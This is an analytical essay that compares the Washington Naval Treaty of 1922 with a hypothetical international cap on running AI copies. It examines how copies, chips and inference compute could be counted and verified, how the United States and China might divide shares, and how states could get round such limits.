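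But the limits also gave supporters of a bigger navy a target to build towards. The Vinson–Trammell Act of 1934 made treaty strength the official goal and authorised 102 new warships over eight years (Chambers, *The Vinson‐Trammel Act*). By 1937 the navy had three carriers, ten cruisers, 41 destroyers and fifteen submarines under construction. Isolationist voters could more easily accept a fleet whose size other countries had already agreed to than one with no stated limit. In his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* (1934), Roosevelt reassured the public that Congress had approved building "up to and not beyond" the treaty figures. He also stressed that the law itself did not order any ships and that Congress still had to vote the money for them.

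Congress stayed cautious about building warships after the limits expired. In 1938, with Japan at war in China, 28 senators and 100 members of the House voted against the first expansion above the old treaty limits. The treaty may have made American underbuilding worse, but Congress was cautious both before and after it.

The treaty did harm the shipbuilding industry. Its building holiday left shipyards without large orders, and skilled workers found other jobs. Admiral Beatty warned in 1921 that Britain would be unable to build modern battleships quickly once the holiday ended. Nobody has calculated how much sooner the British and American fleets would have been ready in the late 1930s if the yards had stayed busy.

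### Did the freeze on Pacific bases leave America exposed?

Even supporters of arms control criticise the treaty's ban on new fortifications. Michael Krepon, who spent his career promoting arms control agreements, ranks it among the three worst provisions in Arms Control Wonk's *Worst Ever Treaty Provisions* (2012). In December 1919 a joint board of the American army and navy had recommended building a first-class naval base at Guam and defending it against any attacker, and the treaty ended those plans.

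A fleet base at Guam might have mattered a great deal. In 1938 a panel of naval officers under Admiral Hepburn reported that a strong one would make the Philippines practically immune to a major attack. *U.S. Navy and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (Harris, 2025) assumes that without the treaty the navy would have had support bases at Guam and in the Philippines.

Congress would have had to pay for the fortifications that the treaty banned, and the evidence suggests that it would have refused. The treaty let the United States fortify Hawaii, but Hoffman says the government spent almost nothing on the base there. In January 1939, the navy asked for $5 million for a breakwater and some dredging to improve the harbour at Guam for seaplanes. The House rejected even this work in February, by 205 votes to 168, although the treaty had expired more than two years earlier. Walsh points out that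 this was not a vote on fortifying the island, and the navy had told Congress that it had no plan to do so.

Admiral Leahy, the navy's senior officer, estimated that a really safe base at Guam would cost about $200 million. Congress refused to spend about $5 million there in 1939, when Japan was already fighting in China, so it is unlikely that it would have paid for the base in the calmer 1920s. The freeze therefore probably prevented little that the United States would otherwise have built, although it did remove the option.

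### Did it push navies towards carriers?

Defenders also credit the treaty with moving money from battleships to carriers, which proved more useful in the Second World War. But according to Hoffman, the American navy's General Board regularly asked for carriers in the 1920s but ranked them last among its requests, with modernising the battleships first. From 1934, with the end of the battleship holiday in sight, the navy always asked for more battleships than carriers.

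The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would almost certainly have been battlecruisers without the treaty. Instead they became large carriers on which the US Navy could learn how to use aircraft at sea. Harris thinks that without the treaty American carriers might have become hybrids, designed mainly as warships and only secondarily to carry aircraft.

The effect was different in Britain. The historian Geoffrey Till, quoted by Costlow, found that the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers or aircraft while politicians hoped for further cuts. The treaty helped carriers by stopping battleship construction, but it also hindered them by encouraging governments to expect smaller navies. In the United States it probably helped more than it hindered, because the two converted ships were much bigger than anything Congress would have bought new.

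### Did it make war less likely?

In the 1920s, the treaty probably did more to improve relations than to prevent any particular war. Lloyd George warned in 1920 that a naval race with the United States would bring "precisely the same tension" as the race with Germany had before 1914. Maurer argues in Goldstein and Maurer that the treaty forestalled a cold war between Britain and the United States. He also thinks two countries with such open political systems were unlikely to fight, though nobody in 1921 could be sure of it.

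It is harder to judge whether the treaty helped bring on the war of 1941 by leaving Japan a chance to strike before American rearmament took effect. To support the view that it did, Costlow quotes Maurer, who called it "a serious strategic blunder" to keep trying to preserve the limits in the 1930s. But Maurer was criticising the leaders of that decade, and in the same essay he praises the original agreement. He thinks Britain and the United States should have used its collapse to rally their voters behind building warships faster.

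Blaming the treaty of 1922 for the war requires showing that the United States would have rearmed sooner without it. The votes on ships and Guam make that doubtful. The war also grew out of Japan's conquests in China and the American oil embargo, which had little to do with battleship ratios. A fleet at full treaty strength might have deterred Japan, and the treaty allowed the United States to build one.

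Kaufman and the political scientist Emily Goldman, who each wrote a book on the naval treaties, draw different lessons from them. For Kaufman, the danger lay in a country expecting a rival to match its restraint. In a passage that Costlow quotes, he points out that American naval building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. Japan did not show similar restraint, and Kaufman thinks America's "may have tempted" the Japanese navy into an unrestricted race.

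Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, is more hopeful. She distinguishes arms control that settles political disputes as well as limiting weapons from arms control that sets only technical limits. She argues that the first kind can change relations between powers as well as regulate their forces. Buckley's account fits this distinction. Hughes tied the ship limits to agreements on China and the Pacific, while the negotiators at Geneva and London argued over cruisers and left politics out. But Buckley rejects Goldman's view that the treaties of 1922 formed a lasting system. He thinks Hughes wanted to solve a few specific problems, and that later governments failed to maintain what he had built.

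Kaufman and Goldman could both be right, since he criticises restraint without a political settlement and she recommends a settlement. But the political agreements failed first, which is a difficulty for Goldman's view. Japan violated the Nine-Power Treaty by seizing Manchuria in 1931, when the naval limits still had five years to run, and it kept to the battleship cap until those limits expired. None of the other powers was willing to fight to enforce the promises about China. Tying the ship limits to a political settlement helped Hughes get his treaty, but it could not keep the peace once Japan's army had decided to break the settlement.

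## Can AI copies be defined and counted as battleships were?

Nobody could count AI copies the way the five navies counted battleships. A battleship was a large, named object, and it counted as one however its crew used it. The number of copies a data centre runs depends on how fast each one works, how much text it has to hold in memory, and how a treaty defines a copy. The chips that run the copies are much easier to count. But newer chips and better software let the same amount of computing power run many more copies, so a cap on chips would limit copies only loosely.

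### Ships and copies compared

| Property | Battleship in 1921 | AI copy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A hull on an open slip, then a ship in harbour | A process in a computer's memory |
| Time to build the first | About three years | Months of training |
| Time to duplicate | About three years | Seconds or minutes, if chips are free |
| Cost of one more | About $40 million | Roughly $1,000 to $22,000 worth of chips, in use only while it runs |
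| Civilian use | None | Most of its use |
| Owners | Five governments | Firms, governments and anyone who has downloaded a model |

The hardware cost of running a copy depends heavily on the chip. In a benchmark published in June 2026, one NVIDIA H200 chip ran on average 1.4 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, according to NVIDIA, which makes most of the world's AI chips. The newer GB300 ran 57.5. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s, close relatives of the H200, at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. If an H200 costs the same as an H100, each copy on it needs about $22,000 of hardware. Even if a GB300 costs twice as much, each copy on it needs about $1,100.

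When the copy stops, its owner can use the chips for something else. A navy that laid up a battleship got nothing back.

Ownership may be the bigger difference. Each government in 1922 could order its own navy to scrap ships. Most AI copies run for private firms and their customers, and no government can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the leading companies. Smaller developers, users of downloadable models, and systems that recommend products or generate images probably account for a good part of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best downloadable model trails the best closed models by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

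The military and civilian versions of an AI system are often the same model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that the defence contractor Anduril works with OpenAI, and Lockheed Martin with Meta, to put advanced models into military tools.

### What counts as one copy?

One set of a model's weights loaded onto chips, the obvious definition of a copy, usually serves many people at once. The chips have to read the weights from memory to produce each token. This is slow, so operators use each reading to produce the next token for hundreds of users.

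Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how the total output of a rack of 72 linked chips changes with the number of simultaneous users. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model with a trillion weights. Its output stops rising at around 870 users if each has supplied about 8,000 tokens of text, and at 130 if each has supplied 25,000. A treaty could count a rack serving 870 users as one copy or as 870 copies.

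If a treaty counted loaded models, a government could comply while serving more and more users from each. Counting sessions, the separate tasks or conversations in progress, comes closer to measuring the amount of work being done, which is what a rival would worry about. But the number of possible sessions varies enormously. Epoch AI estimates the total output of 3.4 million of NVIDIA's recent chips, and dividing that by Epoch's minimum speed of 35 tokens a second per session gives the number of sessions the chips could support.

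| Text supplied to each session (tokens) | Total output (tokens a second) | Sessions at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The chips and the model are the same in every row, yet the top figure is forty times the bottom one. If each rack held one loaded model and the treaty counted loaded models, the total would be about 48,000.

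Sessions can also pause. An AI agent that writes software spends part of its time waiting for other programs to finish, during which it needs memory but hardly any computing. Its operator can save what it has read so far and resume later. Saving 8,000 tokens takes about 280 megabytes by Epoch AI's figures, so one ordinary hard disk could hold thousands of paused copies. Scrapping settled whether to count ships laid up in harbour, but deleting a paused copy would achieve little because the owner could start a new one from the weights almost immediately.

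The number of copies a system can run also depends on how fast each copy must work. The benchmark behind NVIDIA's figures, described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), measures how many coding agents a system can run at once. Adding agents raises the system's total output but slows each agent down, so the benchmark sets several minimum speeds and reports a separate count for each. Artificial Analysis lists these speeds as 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, but NVIDIA's account lists them as 30, 100 and 300.

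Negotiators could define a standard copy by fixing the model, the speed and the amount of text, much as the navies defined standard displacement. But the navies only had to agree on what to leave out when they weighed a ship, while the powers limiting AI copies would need to agree on a reference model, replace it whenever it went out of date, and set a rule for counting every other model in terms of it. A firm could run twenty small models with the computing power that one large model needs, and the small ones might do more useful work or much less, depending on the task.

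### More copies from the same chips

The number of copies that a stock of chips can run is:

copies = chips × output per chip ÷ output per copy

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, and each copy works at 50 tokens a second. The country can run 100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50, or 2 million copies. If its engineers then double the output per chip through better software, it can run 4 million. An inspector who visited the data centre before and after would see the same machines.

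The operator could also reach 4 million copies by slowing each one to 25 tokens a second, or reduce the count to 1 million by running each at 100 tokens a second, and the total work would stay about the same. A country over a limit on copies could therefore comply without losing capacity by running fewer, faster ones.

The figure of 1,000 tokens a second per chip is illustrative but realistic. Epoch AI's estimates for the 3.4 million chips work out to about 150 tokens a second per chip for the longest texts and 5,900 for the shortest.

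In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. At that rate, if the country in the example froze its total computing power, it would still go from 2 million copies to about 3.5 million in a year and roughly 35 million in five years.

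Some of that growth needs new chips as well as new software, so a country that kept its old machines would gain less. The estimate also depends on the method. In May, Epoch AI had projected growth of 3.4 times a year from hardware trends, for a model of fixed size. By either estimate, a count of copies would soon be out of date, whereas a battleship's tonnage barely changed between refits.

### Could computing power play the part of tonnage?

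The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, calls it a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to AI. It says the real competition is over industrial inputs, such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against counting copies but a weaker one against counting chips, because chips are one of those inputs and are physical objects made in a few factories.

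Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also doubt that states could control AI as a whole. They compare AI to electricity and say that banning all of it would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". But they list restrictions on computing hardware as one way to verify a narrower agreement.

Counting chips without measuring their computing power would repeat the mistake of counting ships without weighing them. Epoch AI reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips from the manufacturer Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent, while their computing power doubled. Analysts already use a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip's computing power as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100 chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a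 world total above 15 million at the start of 2026, which Epoch AI estimated from financial reports and analysts' figures.

The H100-equivalent is the nearest thing AI has to the standard ton, but it measures computing power fairly well and copies badly. Scher and colleagues define it by the number of operations a chip performs each second, adjusted for how many bits each number takes up, so an H200 counts as one and a GB300 as about 3.8. At NVIDIA's rates, a country allowed 100,000 H100-equivalents could run 140,000 copies of DeepSeek on H200s. The same allowance would cover only about 26,000 GB300s, but they could run 1.5 million copies.

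NVIDIA had tuned the GB300's software for the benchmark, while Artificial Analysis had set up the H200's software itself and thought it could improve the setup, so the true gap is probably smaller than elevenfold. Much of the gap comes from how the chips share work across a rack and how quickly they move data, and counting operations measures neither. Negotiators could add memory and networking to the definition, but chip designers would then improve whatever remained uncounted.

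Efficiency gains matter less if the aim is to fix the relative strength of two rivals. When both have similar chips and software, the gains raise both counts together and the ratio stays the same. Naval tonnage limits worked in much the same way, since all sides improved their ships within the 35,000-ton limit. A cap on chips would fail if one side's engineers got far ahead, or if its purpose was to keep the world's total number of copies below some dangerous level.

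The chips that run AI copies also train new models, recommend films and simulate the weather, so limiting chips would be a little like capping merchant ships along with battleships. A treaty could instead cap inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. This would track the number of copies more closely and leave other uses unrestricted, but someone would have to check continuously what each chip was doing.

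| What the treaty counts | What a monitor must learn | What could still grow under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Where the chips are and what type they are | Copies per chip, and the share of chips that run copies |
| Inference compute | What each chip is doing, hour by hour | Copies per unit of computing |
| Copies | How many sessions run, on which model, at what speed | The ability of each copy |

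The last row would also need a qualitative limit, like the navies' limit on guns. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A fixed number of copies could become much more capable while a treaty was in force.

### What the 2025 draft borrows from the navies

The draft agreement to prevent premature superintelligence, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed attempt to write such rules. It draws on the Washington treaty in three ways. It sets limits below what the parties already have, as the powers did when they agreed to scrap ships in service. It requires each party to declare an inventory. Its notes cite the navies' duty to tell one another when they replaced a ship.

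Under the draft, parties would count the operations used in training and the chips in each place. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ would be banned. Any group of linked chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to register these chips by location, type and serial number, and would update the register every 90 days. It would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

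Scher and colleagues judge that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

Those thresholds suit a limit on training, in which thousands of chips have to exchange data quickly. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level. But copies can run separately, and the sixteen-chip limit was not designed to stop a government from spreading them over many small sites that would be useless for training a large model.

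But a cap on total numbers can survive some cheating, unlike a ban on superintelligence. If a power were allowed 5 million H100-equivalents, one hidden site of 10,000 would put it 0.2 per cent over. To exceed its allowance by 10 per cent, as Japan did with the *Myōkō* cruisers, it would need fifty such sites, or five hundred sites of 1,000. It would also have to get 500,000 H100-equivalents of chips without anyone noticing.

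Hiding advanced chips from monitors would be difficult while so few companies make them. According to the draft, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features. Monitors could track chips from the factory, much as naval attachés watched the few yards able to build a battleship. China's growing chip industry will make tracking them harder.

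Scher and colleagues do not claim that their scheme would work for running models. They write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. They say that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. A cap on copies falls somewhere between checking for new training and checking what models do in difficulty, because monitors would have to count the copies but not judge what each was doing.

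### Would monitors need to tell military AI from civilian AI?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses and not others. They classify 24 military technologies by two measures.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast it could switch from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, monitors need more information to catch cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing can learn about many others.

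| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few obstacles | Warships: states avoid or restrict inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones: a "dead zone" for agreements |

Warships had big guns and heavy armour that merchant ships lacked, so the powers could rely on their own intelligence to tell the two apart. Judging a ship's weight was much harder, and American intelligence missed the overweight cruisers for a long time. Vaynman and Volpe therefore go too far when they say that intelligence could also verify whether ships met the treaty's limits.

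They place AI in the dead zone because, they argue, military AI will probably look the same as civilian AI from outside, and states will not allow inspections of systems they use everywhere. Of the five technologies they put in that zone, only biotechnology has produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they consider its verification badly flawed. They suggest that states limit how others use AI rather than what AI they possess, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

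Vaynman and Volpe's evidence doesn't cover chips, because their 24 technologies include only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the excluded technologies would also be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence about what would happen if states badly wanted one.

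A monitor has to distinguish military from civilian use only if the treaty treats them differently. A cap on all AI chips would avoid this problem, but it would limit hospitals, banks and software firms as well as armies, whereas the cap on battleships took nothing away from trade or industry. A government would accept such a broad cap only if it greatly feared its rival's AI.

A technology can also move from one category to another. The 1964 missile freeze failed partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles with the same rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s, most of the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change, more than better satellites, with making the later missile treaties possible. States might deliberately create a similar separation.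 In their draft, Scher and colleagues ask governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers, and cite a 1991 treaty that barred the superpowers from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites.

### What monitoring would give away

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is less pessimistic about AI hardware than Vaynman and Volpe. He places it between missile silos, which are easy to see and reveal little else, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. But he warns that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach.

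His example is a deal in which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, each side would want data on the other's chips, networks and workloads. The same data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable the country's computers are, and which facilities work for the military. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival could store the data and analyse them years later with better systems.

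Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts what it shares, leaving its rival less sure of its compliance. Opponents of the deal in the rival country cite that uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. How much doubt is acceptable can't be settled by measurement. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

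The warning applies more strongly to copies than to training, because large training runs happen occasionally but copies run all day. A monitor who knew how many copies were running, at what speed and on how much text would know how busy a rival country's companies were, and might notice when the country's armed forces or intelligence services suddenly became busier.

The best answer is to count something that reveals less, such as chips. Daley's loop depends on a government being able to respond to better monitoring by sharing less, which it cannot do with satellite images, building permits or foreign customs records. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes how the group uses satellite and permit data to track the computing power, electricity use and construction of large data centres. Epoch AI also uses customs and production data to estimate which countries the chips are in. An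 intelligence service can surely do better. A register of chips would therefore reveal fairly little that a rival could not find out anyway, and better outside monitoring would make the register easier to check without giving inspectors more access. AMC Insights (2026), which draws on data from past arms control, similarly predicts that rules for AI will be most feasible with less intensive verification.

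Where outside monitoring isn't enough, Daley proposes "filterability". The monitoring equipment would reveal only what is needed to check compliance with the treaty, and the inspected side could check what the equipment had recorded and passed on. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory in the 1980s worked on this principle. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that the method would work against a hostile state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also treats the trade-off between transparency and security as a serious challenge, but says verification may be workable.

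This answer works much better for chips than for copies. A government could let inspectors count the chips in a military data centre without telling them what the chips were doing. But it could not prove how many copies the chips were running without revealing at least part of what they were doing.

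## How would rival powers divide, get round and leave a cap on AI copies?

The United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, so a treaty that froze present strength would give China a much smaller share than Japan got in 1922. China might still prefer such a treaty to an open race, but the American government looks harder to persuade. Under a cap on copies, each power could run faster or more capable copies, and a limit on inference compute would only partly prevent this. A power that still owned its chips could also abandon the cap within minutes, whereas rebuilding a navy took years.

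### Where the talks stood in late 2026

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI at trade talks for the first time (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping then visited the United States. The two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House named the meetings the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But the leaders signed no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

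These steps are very different from a naval treaty. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no verification or enforcement, and they would not change the balance of AI power.

Export controls on chips were the most important issue for a cap, but the American trade representative said they were off the agenda, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?", 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. It adds that the two sides had not settled who would decide what counts as a serious incident, and that China insisted on equal treatment.

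Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The dispute over chips also remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

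By the end of November the two governments had agreed on no numerical limit of any kind, whether on chips, training or copies.

### What ratio could the two accept?

Hughes based each navy's share on its existing fleet, which avoided an argument about what each one needed. The same rule, applied to computing power today, would give the United States a far larger share than China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at between 9:1 and 12:1.

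| Basis for the shares | United States : China | China's share if the American total is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in place | 9:1 to 12:1 | 8 to 11 |
| The American–Japanese ratio of 1922 | 5:3 | 60 |
| Equality | 1:1 | 100 |

Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 1. To reach a ratio of 5:3, China could grow to 6 units while the United States stayed at 10, or the United States could cut by 83 per cent, to about 1.7 units. The negotiators of 1922 faced a much smaller gap, because Japan's fleet was already close to its share.

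The powers would also need a rule for which country each copy counts against. A battleship belonged to the navy that crewed it. But American firms can download a Chinese model and run it on chips in Virginia, and Chinese firms can rent chips abroad. Huxiu reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models now process about three times as much text as American ones. Counting copies by the model's nationality could therefore give a very different ratio from counting them by the chips' location. Location makes more sense for a treaty between governments, because the government where the chips are can order the operator to switch them off.

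Most existing proposals avoid the question of shares by setting the same limits for everyone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four limit the computing power used for training, the processing speed of the hardware, or both, and none divides a total between countries. Equal limits are easier to write, but they favour the country that is behind. Scher and colleagues admit that their own draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

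### Would China prefer a fixed share to an open race?

Katō Tomosaburō accepted 60 per cent because he expected a race to leave Japan with less. A Chinese leader could reach the same conclusion from forecasts of chip production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, makes very generous assumptions about the output of Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer. It still projects that Huawei will produce only 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If China's total fell behind at a similar rate, a guaranteed tenth of the American total would look attractive.

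The forecast has limits, though. It compares two companies, one of which sells worldwide, comes from an argument for keeping export controls, and ends in 2027. A government that expects its own chip industry to catch up in the 2030s has little reason to freeze its share before then. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could buy because it wanted to build its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

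China's models are also much closer to America's than its chips are. Finke puts the gap between the models at about seven months. Huxiu cites a comparison from Stanford's 2026 AI Index in which people chose the better of two answers. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, which means people would prefer the American model's answer only about 55 per cent of the time. Japan had no similar strength to offset its smaller numbers in 1921, when it had fewer unfinished ships than America and they were no better.

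The United States also has more control over this race than it had over the naval one. Japan built its own battleships, but China's supply of the best chips depends partly on American export licences. Rules issued in January 2026 would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200 chips as Nvidia sells in the United States. AI Frontiers estimates that this could allow up to 2 million chips, a large number compared with the world total of about 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year. China might therefore accept a low ratio if the treaty guaranteed its supply, but it would be foolish to do so if Washington could still cut that supply off.

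China could plausibly prefer a fixed share, especially if its leaders judge the race by chips. The bigger obstacle is that the United States has less reason to offer one than it did in 1921, when taxpayers were paying for the American ships and Congress wanted to stop. Private companies pay for most American AI chips and expect to profit from them, so Congress has no equivalent of the naval budget that Senator Borah attacked. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement in June, and talks that autumn did not produce one.

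### Unequal shares breed resentment, and equality alarms the leader

The Japanese case suggests that fixing a low share for a proud country is risky. Japan's admirals never stopped resenting the 60 per cent ratio, and by 1934 they wanted equality instead of the 70 per cent they had first sought. China would start lower still, at about 10 per cent. Leaving the ratio out of the text, as the Washington treaty did, would not help much, since anyone could work it out from the totals.

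But resentment took more than a decade to end the naval treaty, and did so only in combination with the Depression and political murder. The London treaty of 1930 gave Japan equality in submarines while holding it to 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. An AI treaty could also mix equal and unequal terms. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the two founding members of the council that runs the agreement, and the same training limits apply to both. China could have that kind of equality while accepting fewer chips than the United States.

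Equality in chips would be much harder for the United States to accept. According to Fudan University, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in May 2026 that the country had to preserve its areas of dominance. He thought it would be "dumb" to sell advanced technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" America. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. These statements are bargaining positions as well as beliefs, but no senior American official has suggested giving up the lead.

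There is also a strategic argument against parity, which does not depend on pride. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. The follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. In Gan's example δ is about 0.11, so diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. It accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, then contributes less as the gap narrows. A follower six months behind therefore needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

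The leader has those twelve months to discover that the follower is secretly advancing and to respond. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, its research is faster and it catches up in 4.4 months. Gan calculates that the leader would then need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it. The inputs are illustrative, and several come from another group's scenario, but it is plausible that equal computing power leaves less time to catch cheating.

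An unequal deal might instead include compensation, just as Japan got a freeze on Pacific bases. Scher and Thiergart sketch an extreme case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In it, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and has built a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless development slows. The two then make a mostly one-sided agreement, with monitors watching mainly the American side. China might also get older American models or a share of the economic gains. China's leverage here comes from its ability to start a war, which a ratio based on chips would not reflect.

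### What a cap on copies would leave free

After 1922 the naval competition moved to whatever the treaty left uncapped. For AI copies, the alternatives are easier to reach than cruisers were. The computing power that a country uses to run its models is:

inference compute = copies × tokens per second for each copy × operations per token

A cap on copies limits only the first of these three numbers. Suppose a power runs 2 million copies at 50 tokens a second each, and a treaty makes it halve the number of copies. It could run the remaining 1 million at 100 tokens a second each and produce as many tokens as before.

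| | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 2 million | 1 million |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 50 | 100 |
| Total tokens per second | 100 million | 100 million |
| Time for a job of 1.8 million tokens | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Jobs finished per hour | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The power does as much work as before, and it finishes some projects sooner. A project of ten such jobs, each of which needs the result of the one before, now takes 50 hours instead of 100.

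In practice, running the copies faster would reduce the chips' total output, because chips are less efficient when fewer copies share them. If doubling the speed reduced each chip's output by 30 per cent, the same chips could run only 700,000 of the faster copies. The power would then lose 30 per cent of its output, instead of the half that the treaty was supposed to remove. It could recover this loss by using 43 per cent more chips, which a cap on copies would allow.

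A limit on total inference compute would keep a power from getting round the cap by running its copies faster. If the treaty halved the total, the power could run 1 million copies at the old speed or 500,000 at twice that speed, and either way it would do half as much work as before. The limit would also block some other substitutes, but not all.

| Substitute | Would a limit on total inference compute catch it? |
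|---|---|
| Faster copies | Yes |
| More computing per copy, such as longer reasoning | Yes |
| Copies that work more hours a day | Only if the limit covers total use over time |
| A larger and more capable model | Yes, if each token takes more operations |
| A better model of the same size | No |
| Narrower systems outside the definition | Only if the limit covers them too |
| Chips moved from running models to training them | No |

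A copy can use more computing by reasoning for longer before it answers, or by trying a problem ten times and keeping the best result. It can also start helpers of its own, which a badly written treaty might count as part of the same copy.

The most serious gap in a cap on copies is that it leaves developers free to build better models. Finke points out that even a limit on training would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Nothing in the naval treaties was as intrusive, since they limited the size of guns but did not restrict what designers could study.

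Negotiators would be tempted to exempt narrow systems, such as those that only look for software flaws or only steer drones, to avoid counting every translation program. The London treaty similarly exempted warships below 600 tons. A power could then build up the exempt systems, as Japan did with its torpedo boats. It could also train a narrow system to do general work later, much as Japan put heavier guns on the *Mogami* cruisers. One possible defence is to limit changes to finished models. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft by Scher and colleagues bans further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ operations.

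A cap on copies could backfire if laboratories moved the freed chips into training. In Gan's example, a laboratory uses 45 per cent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 per cent for research on more capable models and 5 per cent for safety research. If a treaty halved the share for customers and the laboratory moved all the freed computing power to capability research, that research would have 45 per cent more. Gan assumes that the speed of progress grows with the square root of computing power, so models would improve about 20 per cent faster. The effect would be smaller if the cap also covered the AI copies that do much of the research, but a cap on running models still needs a limit on training alongside it.

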